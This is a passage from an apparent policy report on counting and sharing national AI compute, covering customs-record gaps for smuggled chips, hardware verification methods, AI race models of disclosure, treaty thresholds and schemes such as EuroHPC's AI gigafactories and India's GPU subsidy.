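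Both sides can be right, since a satellite photograph can show that a data centre is unfinished without showing what is in it. Cost is not much of an obstacle, as high-resolution images sell for between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Finding the sites is a larger problem, especially those of less than 50 to 100 megawatts, which may be in ordinary city buildings. In the United States, analysts can often find a site through its permits, but many other countries do not put these online.

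### Comparing two countries' customs records

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's customs records and an import in the other's. By comparing these records, Juniewicz found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting $0.6 billion, a gap of $3.2 billion.

A smuggler has a reason to lie when the chips leave Malaysia, which requires a permit, but little reason to lie when they reach China, where selling them is legal. In October 2026, Malaysian officials stopped $12.2 million of AI servers bound for another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipping papers described them as electric components. If the shipment had gone through, Malaysia would have recorded no server exports from it, while the importing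 country might well have recorded servers. About 260 such shipments would account for the whole gap between Malaysia's and China's records.

Gaps can also have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, but this normally adds only a few per cent. Goods that pass through a country on their way elsewhere may appear in only one set of records. Customs officers may also file the same machine under different codes, which matters a great deal for AI hardware.

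The trade between Taiwan and the United States shows how much, because both governments record it carefully and neither has much reason to hide it. Data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* cover the three customs codes that include most AI servers and parts. For January to July 2025 they add up as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Customs code | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwanese exports to the US |
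|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| Total | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The totals differ by less than 4%, but Taiwan's figure for the middle code is almost four times the American one. Someone who looked only at that code might conclude that $24 billion of goods had gone missing in transit. The totals are also unreliable over short periods. In February 2025, Taiwan recorded $7.3 billion of exports and the United States recorded $5.3 billion of imports.

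The Malaysian gap is proportionally larger than any of these, and it is consistent with the court cases and seizures. But it covers only one category, servers, and some of it may come from honest differences in customs coding. Countries could improve this method most by agreeing on a separate customs code for AI accelerators and the servers that contain them. The existing codes also cover ordinary computers and parts, and they record money rather than computing power.

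Even with better codes, customs records would miss a shipment that both the sender and the receiver misdescribe. They would also miss chips that a country makes for itself, such as those Huawei's partners make in China, and compute that a company rents abroad, because renting sends only data across the border.

### What the hardware itself could report

Ansari reviews 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI compute, verify claims about it or enforce rules, and rates how close each is to working. Several that would help with a shared statistic are ready now. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill them. Data centres already meter their electricity, and inspectors can visit a site and count the chips.

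Inspectors could check a random sample of racks instead of counting them all. If one rack in ten at a site is empty and an inspector opens 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one empty rack is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. But visits take a lot of staff time, and a site can change after the inspector leaves. Each company's billing records cover only the chips its own customers rent. Electricity readings can't be used to tell AI from weather forecasting, and Ansari finds no published study of how often they would mislead.

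Ansari rates both a chip registry and software checks of a chip's location as possible in the near term. The registry would give each chip an identity and track it from manufacture to disposal. To check location, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds.

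A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may be busy, so the method needs servers fairly close to the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take a few dozen servers, costing less than $1 million over several years. The method would miss chips that are switched off or disconnected from the internet, and older chips that cannot reply securely.

Metering inside the chip is further away. A meter could count the operations a chip performs, which would give governments their first direct measure of compute used rather than owned. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Secure versions exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, so a national total from such meters is unlikely before the early 2030s.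 Ansari's ratings come from published research, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

Ansari's main finding is that the tools a binding treaty would most need are the least developed. A statistic needs only a count of chips and some assurance about where they are, which a registry, location checks and occasional visits could provide without secure meters. Some of the more ambitious designs would also let an outside authority slow a chip down or switch it off, a power that a registry does not need and that countries importing their chips have good reason to refuse. China could still decline to list Huawei's chips in a registry run by foreigners, and statisticians would then have to go back to estimating from rooftop fans, as at Horinger.

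## Would shared knowledge of compute reduce danger?

Registries and inspections cost money and expose secrets, so governments need a reason to accept them. The four main arguments for disclosing national compute require different data.

A compute threshold should mean the same thing in every country, because a developer may train a model in one and sell it in another. The EU and California already differ over whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Their limits may also change at different times. Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. These differences are a reason to share definitions, but governments could agree on how to count a training run without telling each other how many chips they have.

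Donors can't tell where a gift of chips would make the most difference unless they know how much compute each country already has. A gift of 1,000 H100s would multiply a country's compute by six if it started with 200, but would increase it by only half if it started with 2,000. Only the countries that want aid have to report their compute for this purpose, and they have a reason to do so.

A future limit on AI development would need an agreed count of chips or training runs, and a much stricter one than aid requires.

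The last argument is that rivals who misjudge each other may race harder. A government that overestimates a rival's compute may rush to build more, or let its developers take fewer precautions. The best-known historical example is the "missile gap" of the Cold War. Of the four arguments, only this one requires rivals to reveal their totals before they have agreed on anything else.

### The missile gap

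In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter of the CIA's collection on the episode, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, finds no solid evidence behind the number. The agencies had earlier predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 long-range bombers. Then CIA analysts noticed that the bombers' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14 or 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building them in batches of five, not ten as the forecast had assumed. This discredited the bomber forecast, but Air Force intelligence kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

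The estimates for 1961 fell as that year approached and evidence came in. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a declassified report from September 1961, gives the figure that ended the scare. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the number the Soviet Union really had.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in 1961 | Dissenting views |
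|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | Army and Navy lower |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | Air Force at least 120, Army and Navy "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | Air Force about 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | |

The United States had 40 at the time, so the gap was in its own favour. American analysts learned this mainly from satellites. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also told the CIA and the British that the Soviet missile force was largely a bluff.

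Soviet secrecy made the error possible, and several people had reasons to prolong it. The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles, and the Democrats wanted an issue for the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that people compared forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build with how many the United States planned to build. People could make the same mistake with announcements of giant data centres, since a campus planned for 2030 may never reach its full size.

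Emery-Xu and colleagues think a dangerous build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real strength. The disclosure would have had to be credible because Khrushchev wanted to be overestimated. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. He would presumably have inflated the number in a voluntary report.

The United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet force. It had 40 ICBMs that year and more than 1,000 in 1965. Some of the new missiles were probably too far along to cancel, and the September estimate still expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The missile gap is therefore good evidence that secrecy and boasting lead to overestimates, but it only weakly supports the idea that correcting an overestimate leads to restraint.

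### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Accurate information could even increase the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reach this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team starts with a capability level, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

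A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ so much that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what its rivals are doing. With two teams, the solutions are as follows, with full safety wherever a formula gives more than 1:

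- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose μ ÷ 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability ÷ (1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its lead ÷ e.

Suppose that μ is 2, e is 1, and teams A and B have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety, and A wins with no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.7 and B chooses 0.6. A wins by 0.7 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 30%.

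If both capabilities are public, A sees that its lead is only 0.2 and cuts its safety to 0.2, which gives it a score of 1.2. B can match that score only by giving up safety altogether, but disaster would then be certain and B would gain nothing from winning. If A were any more careful, B could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. A wins again, but the risk of disaster is now 80%.

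Disclosure lowers the risk if B's capability is only 0.2. When capabilities are private, A doesn't know how weak B is, so it still chooses 0.7 and the risk is still 30%. When they are public, A sees that it is 1.2 ahead and can choose full safety. Disclosure therefore makes a race safer when one side is far ahead, but more dangerous when the two are close. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, disclosure raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

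The paper's formulas give these average risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they know nothing, but a government can hardly keep its own developers from knowing how capable they are. The choice about disclosure is therefore between the last two columns, where the results are mixed. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer with public information whenever μ is below about 1.7. With five bitter rivals, disclosure makes almost no difference, and the number of rivals matters far more. The paper's abstract says that danger increases as teams learn more about each other, but the paper's formulas support this only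 under some conditions.

### When luck matters

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption. They give the trailing team some chance of winning, which depends on a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race:

probability that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

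The change can reverse the conclusion about disclosure. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only if m is above about 6. When luck plays a larger part, cutting safety improves a team's odds less, so two teams that discover they are close have less reason to cut it. A team that learns it is far behind can still give up the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the risk rises if the loser's tests, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. That assumption may fit AI better, because several companies build powerful systems at about the same time.

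Historical cases illustrate the model. After the Soviet Union publicly launched its satellite, the United States prioritised its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 and did not set off a race with its rivals. These examples show that the mechanism is plausible, but they are too few to test it.

Nobody has measured how decisive AI development is. Models improve fairly predictably with more compute, which suggests that it is highly decisive. But Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and still trailed its competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures, so disclosure might be safer early than late.

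Neither model is about compute. Companies publish their AI models' test scores, so the American and Chinese governments already know that the race between released models is fairly close. Compute totals would show a much wider American lead. Whether that would calm or alarm China may depend on how hostile the two countries are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result from this line of work that a wide gap increases the risk if hostility is high.

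Both models also fix each team's capability at the start, so a team that learns it is behind can only cut safety or accept its position. A real government could instead buy more chips, as the United States built more missiles, and that seems the most likely response to a compute statistic. The models also assume that public information is true, but Khrushchev's boasts were false.

Moreover, the competitors in AI are mostly companies. OpenAI would learn almost nothing about Anthropic from a national total, since most of both companies' compute is in the same country. Publishing figures for each company would come much closer to the public information assumed in the models, which is a reason to prefer national totals.

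### Export controls, targets, secrets and rankings

Disclosure would help the officials who enforce export controls. As Ansari points out, these controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and whether it passes through a third country, but they provide no way to do so. A list of the chips in China's data centres would give officials much of the information they lack.

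China could reply by publishing only a total, as its industry ministry already does. Even from a total, an investigator can estimate smuggling. ChinaTalk's estimates of China's legal imports and domestically made chips add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while the ministry's total for March 2026 was about 1.9 million, and an investigator can guess that the difference is mostly smuggled chips. But because the total is already public, China would lose little by sending it to an international body. It would lose much more by listing its chips by model, and would probably refuse unless the United States promised not to use the list for enforcement. American prosecutors pursuing smugglers would be unlikely to welcome such a promise.

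A register of data centres could also become a list of targets. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another drone damaged a third data centre in Bahrain, according to Clancy and Naugle. The attacks caused outages across the region. A month later Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion site, but did not carry out the threat.

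Iran did not need international statistics to find these buildings. But a detailed register could show an attacker which buildings hold the most valuable chips, which a national total could not. Governments can therefore answer most of this objection by keeping site records within their own countries. That would be harder under a treaty that relied on foreign inspectors.

Companies have their own reasons for secrecy, since competitors could use their compute figures to guess their plans. Delaying publication, giving ranges and reporting only regional totals would hide much of this information, though less in a country with only one or two large operators. Companies can also overstate the harm of disclosure, because analysts already publish estimates of how much compute the largest owners hold.

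Finally, countries with little compute may fear that a record of how much each country has will be used to set limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, which roughly matched the strength of their fleets at the time. Japan came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

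It is reasonable for countries to fear that counting compute will lead to quotas, since the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set quotas for most of them. They could protect themselves by agreeing in advance that no one may use the first count as a baseline for limits. Any limit could also apply to each training run or data centre, so that it is the same in every country. Counting compute does not itself set quotas, and a country with almost none may find proof of its shortage useful when it asks for help.

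### How accurate would the count have to be?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this second approach. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably cause a catastrophe if developers built it with present methods. MIRI proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt its development. The draft has these limits:

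| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, monitored from 10^22 |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips in a site without monitoring | 16 H100s or the equivalent |

The ban would cover most of today's leading models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit, and the largest known training run used more than 900 times the limit. Developers could get around a fixed limit by finding more efficient methods, so the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

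According to the draft, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22. This is right if the chips run at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers they would need two weeks.

The number of chips needed to break the ban in 30 days, again at half the peak 8-bit speed, is:

10^24 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 2.592 × 10^6 s) ≈ 390 H100s

About eight servers, holding 65 chips, would be enough for one of these banned training runs if it lasted six months. Even 390 chips are about one in every 50,000 of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of smuggled chips in China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those two figures is large enough for more than 3,000 banned runs at once, at 390 chips each.

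A higher limit would be much easier to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. The "Compute Pause Button" proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. Two others, by Miotti and by Aguirre, set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. To exceed 10^27 FLOP in 30 days, a developer would need about 390,000 H100s and a site drawing roughly 550 megawatts, which would be very hard to miss in satellite images. Over six months, the developer would need only 65,000 chips and a site drawing about 90 megawatts, which is near the smallest size that analysts can reliably find. The 390 chips that would break MIRI's limit in a month need only about half a megawatt.

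Even the higher limit would cause disputes over measurement. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, is 6% below that limit. The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in developers' own estimates, so nobody could be sure from an estimate that close whether the model had broken the treaty. Aguirre's proposal also bans processing speeds above 10^20 FLOP per second, the same figure as in the American executive order of 2023, so inspectors would again have to agree on the numerical precision before they could apply the limit.

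The uses of a count differ enormously in the errors they can tolerate:

| Use | Tolerable error |
|---|---|
| Deciding which countries most need aid | A factor of two or more |
| Showing that the United States has more compute than China | A factor of two in each total |
| Applying the EU's threshold to a model | 30% |
| Enforcing a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP | A few hundred hidden chips in the whole world |

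A donor who believes a country has 500 H100s would probably make the same decision if they knew it had 1,000. Donors can also work from samples and estimates, because errors in different places partly cancel out. Treaty inspectors can't rely on this, since one hidden site is a violation however accurate the rest of the count is. Ansari argues that inspectors would not need tamper-proof chips as long as tampering left traces they could find, which is how international nuclear inspections work. That would help with registered chips but not undeclared ones.

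The date when counting begins matters in the same way. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, chips sold before a registry opened would make up only a ninth of the total two years later, and a statistician could estimate that share. But if the registry had opened at the end of 2025, those older chips would amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and inspectors enforcing MIRI's limit would have to trace nearly all of them.

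## How could countries share access to compute?

A donor needs a much rougher count of compute than a treaty inspector does, so countries can start sharing it before they agree on how to measure it. Four arrangements are possible. They differ in who pays, who owns the machines and who decides which users get time on them:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the machines | Who allocates the time | Example |
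|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ownership | Member governments | A joint body | The joint body and each member, for their own shares | Europe's public supercomputers |
| Subsidised rental | Users and a government | Private companies | The government | India's GPU scheme |
| Guaranteed access by contract | Investors build, governments promise to buy | A private consortium | Each government, for the time it bought | Europe's planned gigafactories |
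| Global fund | Donors | Depends on what the fund buys | The fund's board | The UN's proposed fund |

### Joint ownership of supercomputers

The largest working example of countries sharing compute is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys and runs supercomputers. The European Commission, 38 participating countries and three private members sit on its board. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists €4.1 billion from three EU programmes, and national governments match this funding.

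Countries can share a supercomputer by owning it jointly, as they do with LUMI in Finland. EuroHPC paid half the cost and allocates half the time to users across Europe. Finland and ten other countries paid the rest, and each gets time in proportion to its contribution. Researchers apply for computing time for a particular project.

EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It has also invested €2.6 billion in 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries. The factories combine computers suited to AI with staff who help small companies for free. Thirteen smaller "antennas" complement the factories.

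This system works well for many modest projects but not for a single very large one. The most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions in the first section, matching the largest known training run would take all of JUPITER about 570 days, during which its other users would have no access.

### A promise to buy time

For its next step, the EU has chosen contracts over ownership. It wants private consortia to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", each with several times JUPITER's capacity. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide them into two sizes:

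| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Participating countries must at least match the EU's money. In return, the EU and these countries receive machine time over five years, and they start paying only when the site is ready. The consortium raises the €4 to 5 billion that EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to cost, but it can show lenders that it already has a reliable customer.

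The EU may contribute at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so a medium consortium would have to spend about €2.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €500 million. At the price of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, that would buy more than twice the minimum number of chips. The power requirement also suggests more chips than the minimum. A medium site needs 120 megawatts after expansion, enough for roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents if it uses Nvidia's B200s.

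At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would have 220,000 H100-equivalents at opening and 600,000 after expansion. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million in December 2025. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from about 44 million in mid-2026, it will reach about 275 million by mid-2028, and 600,000 would be about 0.2% of that.

Governments would control only part of this capacity. In the first phase the EU and the participating countries would spend at least €2 billion on machine time. Suppose that they pay €2 for an hour of one H100-equivalent, a price chosen for illustration. Five years have 43,800 hours, so the calculation is:

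€2 billion ÷ €2 per hour = 1 billion hours

1 billion hours ÷ 43,800 hours ≈ 22,800 H100-equivalents

This is about a tenth of the opening capacity. The same money would buy more at a lower price, and the tender calls for large discounts, but the price also has to cover software and support. Commercial customers would use the remaining capacity.

### Who gets the time?

EuroHPC's board chooses the winning consortia with the help of independent experts and a financial institution. According to EuroHPC JU's answers to bidders' questions, individual governments have no part in the evaluation, so that they cannot favour their own companies. Each government then decides how to use its share of the computing time, and may resell it.

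Each host country mainly pays for the site on its own territory, so the scheme is less collective than its name suggests. If a project has 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, the EU spends four-fifths of its money at the larger site and the rest at the smaller. Countries without a site can buy computing time under the same contract, but they don't have to.

A government would also find it difficult to train a very large model this way. A training run needs many chips in one block for weeks, but the consortium only has to provide such a block on a "best-efforts" basis, around the work of its other customers. The 22,800 chips in the example would also be spread over seven sites. Even if they worked together perfectly, they would need about 600 days to match the largest known run.

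Governments will initially take 40 to 50% of the compute time as finished services rather than for training. These services include ready-to-use AI models for public offices and small companies. The rest of the time will come with tools for developers who want to build or adapt models themselves.

### Two years without a contract

In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, as Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* recalls. EuroHPC expected to invite bids in February 2026 at the earliest and did so on 30 July. The original deadline was 12 November, but it has moved several times:

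| Date of report or notice | New deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2026 | 3 December for all bids | No bids yet, according to the press |
| 5 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 for medium sites | Governments need time to approve their budgets |
| 30 November 2026 | 30 December for large sites | Bidders need more time |

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports the lack of bids in October. This is weak evidence of low interest, since consortia preparing projects worth billions have little reason to bid three weeks before the deadline. The budget problem is better documented, because EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives it as the reason for the second change.

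El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission still expects to choose the winning gigafactory bids in early 2027. The winners then have up to 18 months to open their sites. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target, but a medium site that signs its contract in spring 2027 could open as late as autumn 2028.

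The expansion is even less certain, because the EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, but the other €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

Eighteen EU members had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the end of July, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Austria and the Netherlands, which had not, were among ten countries that signed a statement supporting the plan but listing concerns to resolve before the call (Council of the EU, 2026). Those concerns may not be why the two countries didn't sign the agreement.

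### How European would the gigafactories be?

Under the tender, a European-controlled company or public body must lead each consortium, the site must be in the EU, and its operating data must stay there. A public body with representatives of the Commission and the paying governments must approve changes of ownership and any sensitive foreign users.

Large commercial customers, including American hyperscalers, may rent part of a gigafactory and run their own services on it without meeting all the sovereignty requirements. Open Future, a think tank, objects that the companies most able to fill such large sites are the ones Europe is trying to depend on less. According to the tender, these customers help to make a site viable in its early years, and consortia should have a plan for gradually adding customers from across Europe's AI sector. How well those plans work will depend on how quickly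 European demand grows.

Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. The tender calls for sites that are immune to foreign law, but EuroHPC told bidders in its preliminary briefing that anyone who buys American processors must comply with US restrictions on their use. Even a consortium that kept its customers' data out of reach of American courts could therefore have to refuse a customer because of a US export rule.

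### India's subsidised rental

India started faster because its government subsidised access to private companies' GPUs instead of waiting for new buildings. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, companies offer GPUs at prices set by tender. Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply to use them, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill. In January 2025, the government announced that companies had offered about 18,700 GPUs. By late 2025 the number had reached about 38,000, at an average subsidised price of 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. In February 2026 the government said it would add another 20,000.

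If 65 rupees is 60% of the full price, the government pays about 43 rupees for each hour. Keeping all 38,000 GPUs rented for a year would cost it about 14 billion rupees, or roughly $160 million. The government does not have to finance the hardware or find a use for it once it is obsolete. But a rental subsidy only works if companies have chips to rent out, and in a shortage some of the money may just raise prices.

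The government also has to choose between a few large users and many small ones. It gave one company, Sarvam AI, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. That is more than a tenth of the GPUs in the scheme and comes to about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek reported for V3. Equal shares would have given hundreds of applicants a useful amount of compute, but none of them enough to train such a model.

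India pays part of the rent on AI chips for approved users who live there. A group of countries could do the same for approved users in any member country, wherever the chips are. A country with no data centre could join immediately, though its users would depend on the laws of the country that hosts the machines.

### Could middle powers train a frontier model together?

A more ambitious proposal is to pool compute solely to train models at or near the frontier. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a coalition of middle powers could do this. The paper's 29 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative hosts it.

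Their economic argument is that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training one does not. A coalition of ten countries would therefore pay to train one model instead of ten. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the model in proportion, much as countries contribute to the physics laboratory CERN. The coalition would have a few central sites and leaders who could make decisions quickly.

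The paper's estimates of cost start from two figures for 2025: $480 million for a leading training run and $3 billion for the hardware of a leading cluster. Abecassis and colleagues multiply the first by 2.4 each year and the second by 1.9, in line with past growth. Compared with evidence from 2026, their main assumptions look like this:

| Assumption | Blueprint | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
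| Leading training run in 2026 | $1.1 billion | $0.7 to 1.3 billion |
| Leading cluster in 2026 | $5.7 billion | About $17 billion |
| European gigafactories | Five by 2027, with at least 100,000 chips each | None before 2028, with minimums of 25,000 or 40,000 at opening |
| EU money | Over €20 billion | €1 billion committed, €4 billion more planned |

The estimate for a training run is sound. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need 330 million hours to match the largest known run at 8-bit precision, and twice as many at 16-bit. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $0.7 to $1.3 billion.

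The estimated cost of a cluster is much too low. The largest site now has more than a million H100-equivalents, and that many would cost about $17 billion at Blackwell rack prices, excluding the building and power supply.

The cost of one training run is also a poor guide to the cost of competing. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may do several such runs a year, and experiments use much of their compute. OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, roughly half of them for research. Renting that half at $2 an hour each would cost about $15 billion a year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to the same amount each year for one group of data centres.

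Ten rich countries could each afford $1.5 billion a year, so the coalition is financially possible. But it would need far more money than governments have promised to the gigafactories, and the amount it needed would rise as its competitors expanded.

The compute already in these countries is hard to pool. The paper counts only 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries outside the United States. This is an undercount, because it uses Epoch AI's cluster data, which cover 10 to 20% of the world total. If coverage is similar in these countries, the true figure is between about 400,000 and 800,000. Many owners have already committed their chips to other work, and the chips are spread across sites that would have to exchange data constantly during a training run. Abecassis and colleagues think distributed training can partly solve this, but they acknowledge that concentrated compute would still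 have an advantage.

The paper also argues that the coalition could attract the researchers it needs. Of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either work outside the United States and China or come from other countries. This figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who left for American companies years ago. The paper proposes to win them back with high salaries, a public mission and enough compute, so the coalition would need to secure the compute before it could recruit them.

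### Would it be better to use open models?

A coalition could save money by downloading open-weight models, the best of which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues give two reasons this may not last. Licences can forbid some uses, and Meta's Llama licence forbids most military work. Also, as models become more dangerous, the American and Chinese governments may stop companies from releasing them. A country that had never trained a large model would then lack both the model and the people who could build one.

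This is a good argument for keeping the ability to train models, but a weaker one for matching the frontier. A coalition could maintain a fallback like SK Telecom's Korean model, whose servers would cost roughly $53 million, for a small fraction of the price of a frontier programme. It would need the frontier programme only if being several months or more behind did serious damage. Abecassis and colleagues think it would, because leading countries could use better models for cyberattacks and to speed up AI research.

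### A global fund

Neither the European programme nor the proposed coalition would do much for countries that have almost no compute. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of a UN advisory body, recommended a global fund to help them. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money or machine time, and the fund would pay for shared computing as well as data and training. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. Contributions would be voluntary, and he did not list any pledges.

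If the fund spent its $3 billion entirely on hardware, it could buy about 1,000 Blackwell racks, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 1% of what the largest chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. If it rented H100s at $2 an hour, it could keep about 34,000 running for five years. The second figure is much smaller because the rent also pays for the building, electricity, staff and the owner's profit. If the fund bought the hardware, it would need more money to house and run it.

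If 34,000 chips were divided equally among a hundred countries, each would get about 340. A country could use its share to adapt existing models to local languages or run them for public services, but it would need almost a year to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run. A fund of this size could therefore help researchers in the Compute Desert significantly, but it could not make their countries competitive in frontier AI.

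### How far does the comparison with vaccines go?

One model for such a fund is Gavi, the alliance that has helped poor countries buy vaccines since 2000. Gavi pools donors' money and many countries' orders to get lower prices from manufacturers. Recipient countries pay part of the cost, and their share rises with their income until they pay the full cost. Donors, recipients, UN agencies and vaccine makers have seats on its board.

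A compute alliance could copy these rules by ordering machine time for dozens of countries at once and asking richer members to pay more. It could also copy Gavi's advance market commitment of 2009, in which donors promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of a pneumonia vaccine if companies supplied it to poor countries. Governments already make a similar promise for the European gigafactories, agreeing to buy machine time before anyone builds the site.

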